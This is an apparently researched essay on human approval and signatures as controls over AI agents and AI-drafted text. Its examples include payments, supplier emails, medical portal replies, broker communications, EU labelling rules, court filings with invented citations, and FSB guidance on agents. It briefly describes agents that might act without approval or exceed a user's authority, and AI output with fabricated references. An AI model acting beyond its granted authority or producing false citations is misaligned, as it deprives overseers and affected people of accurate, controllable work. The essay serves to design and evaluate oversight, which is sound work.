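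Each Profile also gets an overall grade. In an "asserted" Profile, nobody has run any tests, and the institution may claim only "This is what we believe we have deployed". In a "validated" Profile, the institution has tested the agent in its own environment, and in a "verified" one, an independent assessor has run the tests. The agent's autonomy, area of use, permitted actions and controls are graded separately, and the lowest of the four grades becomes the overall grade. A company that has tested its payment limits thoroughly but only asserts that people review each payment therefore has an asserted Profile.

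A label describes the source of a claim, not its importance. In the table, the company has measured whether the gate blocks unapproved payments, which is fairly easy to do. But it relies on the owner's word that clerks open the payment history, which is the claim that matters most for duplicates. The company could check this claim instead by having the software log which records each clerk opens.

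This suggests that attestations at both levels should ask people to sign only for what the software can't record. If the log shows that Pell had the payment history open for 40 seconds, she need only attest that she compared it with the invoice and found no earlier payment. The attestation becomes shorter and depends less on her memory or honesty.

Nobody yet knows how well the labels work in practice. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent, and that the next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments.

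### Does signing make people more honest or more careful?

An attestation might also improve the review, because the signer knows her name is on it. The experiments below tested honesty, usually by paying people according to results they reported themselves. Honesty matters here because Pell, with hundreds of payments waiting, saves time by claiming to have searched a payment history she skipped, even though she gains nothing from a duplicate payment.

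The best-known result in this area has been discredited. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people lie less when they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people solved maths puzzles at $1 per puzzle and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the top, 37% exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In another, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported about 10% more driving, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty.

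*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six new studies with 5,794 participants. All five original authors joined the team for the last study, a direct repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. By then other publications had cited the 2012 paper 345 times, and governments had tried to build the idea into policy. Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, far more than the reported effect of about 2,400 miles.

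They posted the old data, and a team of anonymous researchers examined it with Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data. In 2021 the investigators reported very strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 500, none had driven more than 50,000, and the new readings showed none of the rounding people normally do when they write down large numbers. The data could not show who was responsible. The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) that September.

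Two years later, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) argued in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had moved rows by hand from one group to another in the puzzle experiment's data, based on traces left in the spreadsheet. The eight suspicious rows all strongly favoured the hypothesis. The bloggers usually ask the original authors for comment first, but this time they did not, partly because they presumed that Harvard had already vetted the claims.

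All of this concerns where on the form people sign. Kristal and colleagues say they have too little evidence to say whether signing is better than not signing. One of their studies found no difference between a signature at the bottom and no signature.

A few other experiments are more encouraging. *Collective Honesty?* found that 2 of 20 people exaggerated their results when the form had a signature at the top, against 9 of 23 when it had none. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more signer had exaggerated. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the chance to sign an oath to tell the truth reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though that difference could plausibly be luck. The better guide is probably *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven larger studies with methods registered in advance. It concludes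 that a written promise might reduce dishonesty a little, and that effects in this field are likely smaller than decades of published work suggested.

So a signature may make Pell slightly less likely to claim a search she didn't make. These experiments don show whether it would help her notice the earlier payment. They also resemble filing an annual tax return more than doing a job in which people sign hundreds of times a day. My guess is that any effect would fade with repetition.

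Real companies would be a closer comparison, but the signature's effect is hard to isolate there. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced the executive's certification along with duties to maintain controls and a threat of prosecution, so if company accounts improved after 2002, any of these could be the reason. Rules that make audit partners sign in their own names pose a similar problem, because audit firms might respond by putting more staff on each audit. A convincing study would compare companies under such a rule with similar companies outside it over the same years.

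### Who takes the blame

One argument for named signatures is that, without them, everyone involved can blame someone else when something goes wrong. This argument holds even if signing makes no one more honest or attentive. The FDA made a version of it in the Federal Register (1997) when it introduced its rule, writing that individuals should be held accountable for actions under their electronic signatures, to deter people from falsifying records.

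That works well for falsification, because people control whether they falsify a record, but less well for a mistake that the signer had little chance of seeing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when automated systems are involved, the blame for such mistakes often falls on the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

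One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged and started the accident.

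Responsibility is more mixed in Elish's example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver may also have been watching a video. When Elish wrote, the driver was the one facing possible criminal charges. The driver's inattention, if proven, would be a failing, but it wouldn't explain why the car relied on a bored person to brake in time.

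Elish examines how the public assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also accepts that the operator doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed, partly because investigators had spent months examining the causes before the press reported the story.

Unlike a safety driver, a clerk at an approval gate can stop and look something up, because nothing happens until she approves it. Whether this gives her real control depends on her authority, information and time, all of which companies can check.

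Authority means she can reject a payment without asking permission, the rejection stops it, and nobody penalises her when the supplier complains about the delay. If a manager can release the payment over her objection, the manager should sign for it. Information means she can see the invoice, the order, the supplier file and the full payment history in the company's records, not just the agent's summary of them. If one subsidiary's payments are missing from her screen, she is deciding without information she needs, much like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the reactor core.

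At three minutes each, 500 payments a day take 25 hours of work, so the company needs at least four clerks. If it employs only one and has her sign the strong attestation anyway, her signature mainly gives the company someone to blame.

The head of accounts payable, not Pell, decides how many clerks there are and what the screen shows, so those facts belong in the attestation she signs for the deployment: four clerks, three minutes a payment, and every subsidiary's payments visible. If a duplicate then gets through because Pell had 40 seconds to check it, the failure can be traced through the signatures to the head of accounts payable, who could have hired more clerks.

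## Approving external communications

A third of the payment company's 30,000 monthly signatures are for emails to suppliers. Each one approves a single action, as a signature on a payment does, but an email is harder to check. A payment has a few fields, each of which can be checked against a company record. An email can contain any number of claims and promises, and the supplier may rely on all of them.

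### What a reviewer has to check

Suppose the agent drafts an email telling Harrow Supplies that the company paid invoice H-0932 on 14 March and will pay the next invoice within ten days under section 6 of the contract. The draft also tells Harrow that it is now cheaper than the company's two other packaging suppliers. The email is polite and clear, but it could be wrong in six ways.

| What to check | Compare it with | Possible error in the Harrow email |
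|---|---|---|
| Facts | The payment record | The payment left on 15 March |
| Sources | The document cited | Section 6 covers deliveries, not payment |
| Promises | The contract, and the reviewer's own authority | The contract allows thirty days |
| Recipient | The supplier file | The address came from a forged invoice |
| Confidential content | What this recipient may know | Harrow learns how its rivals' prices compare |
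| Required disclosures | A checklist for this kind of text | A notice about disputing the amount is missing |

Software can do some of this checking by comparing dates and amounts with the payment record and refusing any address that isn't in the supplier file. But it can't decide whether the company wants to pay Harrow in ten days. That is a commercial decision, and the employee who checks emails may have no authority to make it. A draft that contains a promise should go to someone with the authority to make that promise.

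Disclosures need a checklist because even a careful reader can easily overlook something that isn't there.

The work of checking also grows with the length of the text. If each factual claim is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, an email with six claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 200 claims has an 87% chance. At 30 seconds a claim, checking 10,000 six-claim emails a month takes 500 hours, or about three full-time employees.

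Most of those emails don't need original writing. The company could approve one template and let software fill in the invoice number, date and amount from the payment record. The template would serve as a standing rule, and only drafts that depart from it would need a reviewer. If 3% do, review time would fall to 15 hours a month.

### Why errors survive in well-written drafts

AI output often lacks the cues that reveal a colleague's mistakes. In written work, one such cue is careless prose, because a colleague who rushed the facts has often rushed the sentences too. A language model's prose is just as smooth when its facts are wrong.

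Medicine has the most direct evidence, because many health systems use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors through online portals. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) quotes Sarah Preum, a researcher on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations: "We find that AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details.

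In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch such errors. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors, and recorded whether the doctors corrected the errors before sending the replies. On average the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor addressed all four.

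Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five doctors flagged the error.

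Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Hsu and colleagues would count edits as a sign that reviewers are engaged, but someone auditing an approval log would also find an edit from a doctor who softened the greeting and missed the blood clot.

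The ketoacidosis draft also shows how reviewers can miss an error. Every sentence in a generic reply about stomach viruses can be accurate, but this reply answered the wrong question. A doctor could see that only by going back to the parent's message and working out what the reply should contain.

With only 20 doctors and four errors, the study can't give a precise catch rate, and the rate might be higher or lower in a real queue, where hurrying could put patients at risk. The study also had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so it can't show that the drafts made doctors perform worse. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors could catch a smaller share of the errors in a queue where fewer than four in 18 drafts contain one. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's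 performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Clinicians in real practice seem less willing to use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts had raised the rate from 12% to 20%. In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians also used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Low use is mildly reassuring because an unsent draft can't mislead a patient. But rejecting a draft for being too long doesn't necessarily mean noticing its errors, and the rate of use doesn't measure how many errors were in the drafts clinicians sent.

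### Approval before use at American brokers

American brokers already need human approval for some of what they write to customers. Their self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), defines a retail communication as a written communication to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires an "appropriately qualified registered principal", in effect a licensed supervisor, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first.

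A message to 25 or fewer retail customers is correspondence, which firms can supervise in other ways, for example by reviewing a sample. They can do the same with posts on interactive online forums and with communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. Every communication must still be fair and balanced, and none may contain false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims.

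A newsletter to 5,000 clients needs a principal's approval, while a letter to one client usually doesn't. This distinction works well when people write the letters, because an adviser can write only a limited number in a day. An agent could write to 5,000 clients in an afternoon, wording each letter differently and making different mistakes in each. It isn't obvious whether those letters should count as 5,000 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication.

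FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated texts, partly because the requirement depends on how widely a text circulates and whether it recommends or promotes something. The speed and volume of AI writing add to the difficulty.

The notice also reports that between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Of the 4,501 filed before first use, 24% were noncompliant. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a qualified human reviewer should already have approved all of these, including the roughly 18,000 that were noncompliant.

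New firms, which must file widely distributed communications before use during their first year, did especially badly. Of their 1,295 filings, 889 (69%) were noncompliant, making up about four-fifths of the failures among communications filed before use. A principal at a new firm may not know the standards well enough to spot a breach, but the firm's drafts may also have been worse to begin with.

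These figures don't give a catch rate, because FINRA doesn't know how many faulty drafts the principals stopped. Suppose the principals had every fault they noticed corrected, and 10% of the drafts were still faulty afterwards. They caught two-thirds of the faulty drafts if 30% were faulty to begin with, but only one-sixth if 12% were. Noncompliance can also mean unbalanced wording rather than a false statement, and FINRA doesn't report separately on texts that AI helped to write.

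In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication in advance. Each firm would instead write procedures for deciding which communications need approval before use, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, any performance figures, and past problems with similar communications. A firm that no longer approved every communication in advance would have to train its staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence that it followed its procedures. It could use AI tools in its supervision if it vetted, tested and monitored them.

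FINRA argues that principals could then concentrate on the riskiest communications, and it expects no material loss of investor protection. The reasoning is the same as for small payments. The filing figures don't settle whether FINRA is right, because they could mean either that compulsory approval achieves too little to justify the effort or that things would get worse without it. Telling which is true would require knowing what the principals had stopped.

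Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA has separately amended the same rule to allow specified projections of performance and targeted returns from 1 February 2027. Reviewers will then also have to assess claims about future performance, which they can't check against a record of what happened.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, deals with generative AI more broadly and offers suggestions rather than new rules. Its chapter on the subject, *GenAI*, advises firms to consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. Debevoise & Plimpton's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes this advice as significantly more specific than the previous year's. The chapter also covers agents, which might act without human approval, exceed the user's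 authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. FINRA leaves firms to consider where an agent needs human oversight.

Such logs are useful when an error surfaces months later. If a client complains about a false figure in a letter, the firm can find out whether it came from the model, a document the model had read or the reviewer's own edit. FINRA's member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. A false figure can therefore start in an internal summary that no one had to approve, and an adviser can later copy it into a letter. A principal who checks the letter against that summary will not catch the error, because the two agree.

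### When review removes the AI label

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) confirms.

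The payment company's emails aren't affected, because the European Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 exclude professional correspondence (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines also exclude texts on internal networks and advertisements that make no claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. They do cover an AI-altered investor report on a listed company's website and an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

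The guidelines require one or more people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar, running an automated review or giving cursory approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies, so a publisher that lets an AI tool shorten an approved article would be wise to send it back to the editor. The comparison an approval gate makes before release would catch such a change.

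Firms can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, whose final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But the Commission and the AI Board have formally assessed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

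Commitment 4 of the Code deals with the exemption. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory must have a policy for review before publication, in proportion to its size and resources, and the policy must include at least:

- the name, role and contact details of the person or company with editorial responsibility
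- an overview of the organisational measures and staff that ensure adequate review, and that someone assumes editorial responsibility, before publication

The signatory must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, if they aren't already public. The signatory may record more about the review or its use of AI, but doesn't have to. The Code explicitly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews.

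The exemption thus depends on how a particular text was handled, while the compulsory record describes the organisation's general arrangements. Suppose a listed company publishes an AI-drafted sustainability report with a false emissions figure. Its policy may show that two compliance officers review such reports and that the head of compliance is responsible. An authority couldn't tell from the policy whether either officer had opened the report or checked the figure.

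*Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, concludes that publishers will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible. The advice is sensible, but a documented workflow shows only how reviews are supposed to happen.

### Court filings and invented citations

American federal courts use the lawyer's signature as the control on filings. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading, motion and other paper, or the party to sign if she has no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper to the court certifies, to the best of her knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that, among other things, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further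 investigation. The court can impose sanctions if the paper doesn't meet these requirements.

This certification is useful against AI errors because it carries a duty to inquire. A lawyer who never looked up the cases she cites can't excuse herself by saying she honestly believed they existed.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT and trusted the court decisions it gave him, which were invented. A colleague trusted his research and signed the filing without reading the cases, so the signature added no check. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

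An invented case is one of the easiest errors for a reviewer to find, because a search of a legal database shows within a minute whether the case exists. The doctors who missed the ketoacidosis had to make a medical judgement, but a lawyer who files an invented case usually hasn't looked it up. A better reviewer would therefore make little difference. Holding the filing until someone has opened every cited case would probably do more. The lawyer would still have to read the cases, because a real decision may not support the argument it is cited for.

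The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with invented citations and other AI-generated falsehoods. It had passed 400 decisions by the autumn of 2025 and has kept growing. The total shows that courts meet the problem regularly, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, how many invented citations they removed before filing, or how many the courts missed. A rising count could reflect more use of AI, more suspicious judges or more careless signers. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so it doesn't measure how well lawyers review.

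Court filings are unusual because an opponent has a strong interest in finding mistakes and a judge may look up the cases. Most external communications have no such readers, so their errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government shows that a large professional firm can deliver a document with fabricated references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. After it came out, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to works that didn't exist, including a book credited to a law professor whose work he knew. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its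 fee. The department said the substance and recommendations were unchanged.

Several people at the firm and the client would normally see a report like this before publication. Either nobody looked up the references or nobody acted on the result. A single case can't show how often this happens, and people hear about Deloitte's report because someone caught the errors. But it suggests that a reviewer who reads for argument and structure can accept a false footnote without checking it. Rudge caught the invented book because he knew the field, but a reviewer who didn't could have caught it by searching a library catalogue.

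### Does an exemption encourage good reviewing?

The European exemption rewards firms for reviewing their texts, which might lead them to review well or just to make sure they can say they did.

Consider a firm that wants to publish an AI-drafted article without a label. A proper review costs *g*, while a quick glance costs *h*. If the firm only glances, there is a chance *x* that someone will expose it, at a cost of *F* in fines and lost reputation. Let *e* be the average amount the firm saves because a proper review prevents errors. The proper review is the cheaper choice when

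*g* − *h* < *x* × *F* + *e*

The firm avoids the label whether or not it reviews the article properly, unless someone exposes it, so the formula leaves out the value of avoiding the label. A valuable exemption gives the firm a strong reason to claim that it reviewed the article, but no additional reason to review it properly. That reason has to come from the risk of exposure and from the firm's own losses when it publishes errors.

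There is a good case that these are enough. Suppose that a proper review costs $30, a glance costs $1 and exposure would cost $50,000. The proper review would be worthwhile if the chance of exposure was above about one in 1,700, even if the firm saved nothing by preventing errors. The Commission's guidelines rule out cursory approval, so a firm can't defend a glance as a legitimate review. Someone also has to accept editorial responsibility, and readers can find out who. A company that publishes false figures for investors may face much larger costs than those of a missing AI label.

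The argument against this is that outsiders can see errors but can't see whether anyone reviewed the text. A careful reviewer sometimes misses a false figure, and the article then looks like one that nobody checked. Suppose outsiders find a serious error in one article in 200, and an authority can prove in one in 20 of those cases that there was no real review. The chance of exposure is then one in 4,000, and a cursory review costs the firm less than a careful one unless the firm loses enough from its own errors. The Code makes proof harder because it doesn't require a record for each text.

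On balance, the exemption gives firms a good reason to set up a review process but only a weak reason to make it effective. Firms with a reputation to protect will often review well anyway. The greatest risk is with publishers that produce many articles cheaply and lose little when one is wrong.

A useful record of approval would list the article's main factual claims, the source passage that supports each one, and any corrections the reviewer made. It is hard to produce such a list honestly without doing most of the checking, and an authority could test a few entries in minutes. The list would also let a careful reviewer show what she had checked if an error got through. Requiring only a signature for every article wouldn't help much, since people can sign after a glance.

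If nobody has time to review the article properly, the firm can publish it with the AI label. This is more honest than claiming a review that barely took place, but it doesn't make the article more accurate. The Code notes that the label informs readers of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The firm remains responsible for any false figures it publishes, with or without the label.

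## Approving payments, credit decisions and trades

Banks have two or three people check a payment, even though it is easier to check than an email, because money is hard to recover once sent. In August 2020 three people approved a payment at Citibank, and the bank sent out almost $900 million of its own money by mistake. The error was honest and nobody skipped an approval, so the case is a good test of how well dual authorisation catches such errors. Below, "approval" means approval of a single action unless the text says otherwise.

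### Two people, and a third above the limit

In a company without AI agents, a supplier payment typically goes through four steps.

1. The maker enters the payee, account, amount and date from the invoice. The software records her user name and holds the payment.
2. The checker, who must have a different login, opens the invoice and compares it with the entry.
3. If the amount is below a set limit, the checker's acceptance releases the payment. Above the limit, a more senior approver has to release it.
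4. If anyone changes the payment along the way, the earlier approvals lapse and it returns to the checker.

The software has to enforce the separation between preparing a payment and approving it. If a manager lends out her password, one person can do both while the record shows two names.

Some firms make the second step stricter by hiding the maker's figures from the checker. The checker types the amount and account number again from the invoice, and the software stops the payment if the two entries differ. This works well against typing errors, because two people rarely mistype the same digit, but it doesn't catch a forged invoice, because both people enter the same false details.

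The limit saves senior people's time, but it sorts payments only by size. In the running example, all fifty wrong payments are for $20,000, so a limit of $25,000 would send none of them to the third person. The limit also has to apply to the sum that will leave the bank, which is not always the sum staff intend to send.

### Citibank's Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 opinion in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* describes what happened. The Second Circuit relied largely on his account in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), which notes that the parties disputed few of the facts.

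Revlon wanted to pay its lenders about $7.8 million in interest. At the same time, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a different one. The easiest way to do both in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and the staff would divert the principal to a "wash account", which keeps money inside the bank.

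The entry screen had several boxes, each with a space for an account number. According to Citibank's manual, keeping the principal in the bank required ticking three of them, "front", "fund" and "principal", and entering the wash account's number in each. The maker, a contractor in India, filled in only "principal".

Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. The checker, another contractor in India, saw the wash account in the "principal" field and thought that was enough. He emailed the approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager replied that it looked good and that the principal was going there.

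As the checker completed the last steps, a warning appeared that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Some money was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning looked correct, and he clicked "yes" to continue. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million, more than a hundred times the intended interest.

The maker noticed the discrepancy the next morning, but the manager at first thought the software was broken and wrote to the technical staff that the wash account selection wasn't working. All three men had checked the entry against the same false belief about the screen. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have accepted it too. Because the reviewers' chances of missing the error weren't independent, multiplying them together would understate the risk that everyone would miss it.

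Two other checks might have stopped the payment. One was to compare the screen with the manual. The other was to show the total about to leave the bank, $894 million, beside the total Revlon had asked to pay, $7.8 million. An approver could notice that difference without understanding Flexcube.

The payment also looked right to the people who received it. Judge Furman found that the transfers matched the outstanding principal and interest to the penny, and that no mistake of this size or nature seemed to have happened before. He let the lenders keep the roughly $500 million they had refused to return. The appeal judges disagreed in September 2022. Law360's *2nd circ gives citi win in 500m revlon wire transfer fight* (2022) reported their view that the loan wasn't yet due and the repayment was surprising enough that the lenders should have asked about it. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11,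 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a case page that the outlet kept updating, lists settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022.

The appeal depended on why Revlon would repay this loan at that time, a question none of the three approvers had reason to raise while looking at account fields. A reviewer who has to write one line on what a payment is for, and what total should leave the bank, has some chance of noticing that the entry does something else.

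### Two later errors at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell shares worth $58 million and instead created an order worth $444 billion. A pop-up showed him 711 warnings. He could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and he could dismiss all the warnings at once. Automatic controls blocked part of the order, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled it. In May 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published notices describing the error and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. They criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

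In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. The employee who entered the payment was working in a rarely used screen where the amount field already contained fifteen zeros, which the employee had to delete. A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about ninety minutes after the credit went through, and Citigroup reversed it. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

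The third employee may have been more careful than the other two, but was also looking at something different. An $81 trillion error is easier to spot on a balance sheet than as extra zeros on an entry form. For the duplicate invoice in the running example, this suggests giving the second reviewer the supplier's account history instead of the invoice and purchase order that the clerk has just read.

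### What the Financial Stability Board proposes for agents

Financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection and customer service, as Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft that this international body of financial authorities published on 10 June, covers agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money. It lists three controls:

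- human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value
- restricted access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions

The draft is not binding and does not specify a value for the payment limit. Its second control is the strongest because it applies to payments of any size. The first control alone would let an agent send any number of payments just under the limit.

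The wording also doesn't stop a bank from counting its agent as the maker, so only one person has to approve the payment. If that person relies on the agent's summary of the invoice, a misreading by the agent passes through both steps, much as one misunderstanding passed through three people at Citibank.

The Financial Stability Board lists the belief that human involvement ensures oversight as one of the misconceptions that can undermine it. Reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The Board's draft therefore suggests measuring and rewarding the quality of their decisions, because a clerk whose manager counts only payments per hour has an incentive not to stop and look something up. Firms should also investigate when reviewers always approve an agent's recommendations, or override them so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong goal.

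The draft describes several forms of oversight, from approving every decision to setting the limits within which an agent works. It accepts that some monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treated the use of AI for monitoring as the draft's main message. The firm and its people remain accountable even when AI does most of the monitoring.

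When individual decisions come too fast for people to approve, people can approve the rules behind them instead, as in one of the draft's case studies. At a large international bank, an agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, and fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though other things could have contributed, and the case study doesn't say how many rules the analysts rejected. But an analyst's hour is far better spent reviewing a rule that will affect millions of payments than glancing at a few hundred of those payments.

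Trading has the same problem with speed. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own, but firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare trade instructions. A person can approve these instructions if they can wait a minute. When orders can't wait, firms authorise the algorithm before it runs and rely on hard limits and a "kill switch" to stop it. In the London error, the trader dismissed a warning, which shows why a limit has to reject a bad order outright.

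The Financial Stability Board published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the board says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The board also dropped its June suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is good for payments, because a bank that thinks of its agent as an employee is more likely to count it as one of the two people in a dual authorisation. The final report also has a section on change, and the board shares the concern of Hsu and colleagues that new tools can change what an agent does, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have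 Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reported.

### What the industry replied

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other market firms, broadly supported the June draft but objected to any suggestion that every use of AI needs human oversight. In its letter of 21 July, GFMA (2026) argued that automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may work well for lower-risk and internal uses, and that they are easier to sustain than manual reviews that add no value. It also wanted regulators to treat the draft's case studies as illustrations, so that examiners don't turn them into requirements.

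As a trade association, GFMA has an obvious interest in fewer mandatory reviews, but it has a point about low-risk uses. Nobody gains from a manager approving each summary of an internal meeting. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that wires money, and GFMA doesn't claim in its letter that it does. The October version is compatible with most of what GFMA asked for, because an approval trigger based on risk also determines which actions need no approval. The dispute will probably shift to where each bank sets its triggers, and a bank that sets them by size alone will miss the $20,000 duplicates.

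### What a signed payment mandate records

In another reply to the consultation, Design Pty agreed with the controls but pointed out that the draft treats human approval as a control without explaining how to create an approval, produce evidence of it or verify it later. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent has to know whether a customer authorised it, and can't rely on the agent's claim alone.

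Signed mandates are one way to show that a customer approved a payment. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. A mandate in AP2 is a digital record of what a customer authorised, with a cryptographic signature that lets others detect any later change. At launch, AP2 had three kinds of mandate.

| Mandate | What it records |
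|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | What the customer wants the agent to buy, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time |
| Cart Mandate | The exact items, the price and the seller |
| Payment Mandate | For the bank and card network: that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present |

A customer might ask an agent to find two concert tickets. If she is present when it finds them, the seller signs the cart to confirm the offer, and she checks the cart and signs it too. Her signature approves one specific purchase, with a definite amount and payee, as dynamic linking requires for European payments.

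If a user wants an agent to buy concert tickets at midnight while she sleeps, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand that specifies the band, two tickets and a maximum total of $200. The agent can complete the purchase when it finds tickets that meet these terms. The mandate acts as a standing rule, and nobody reviews the actual cart before the payment goes through.

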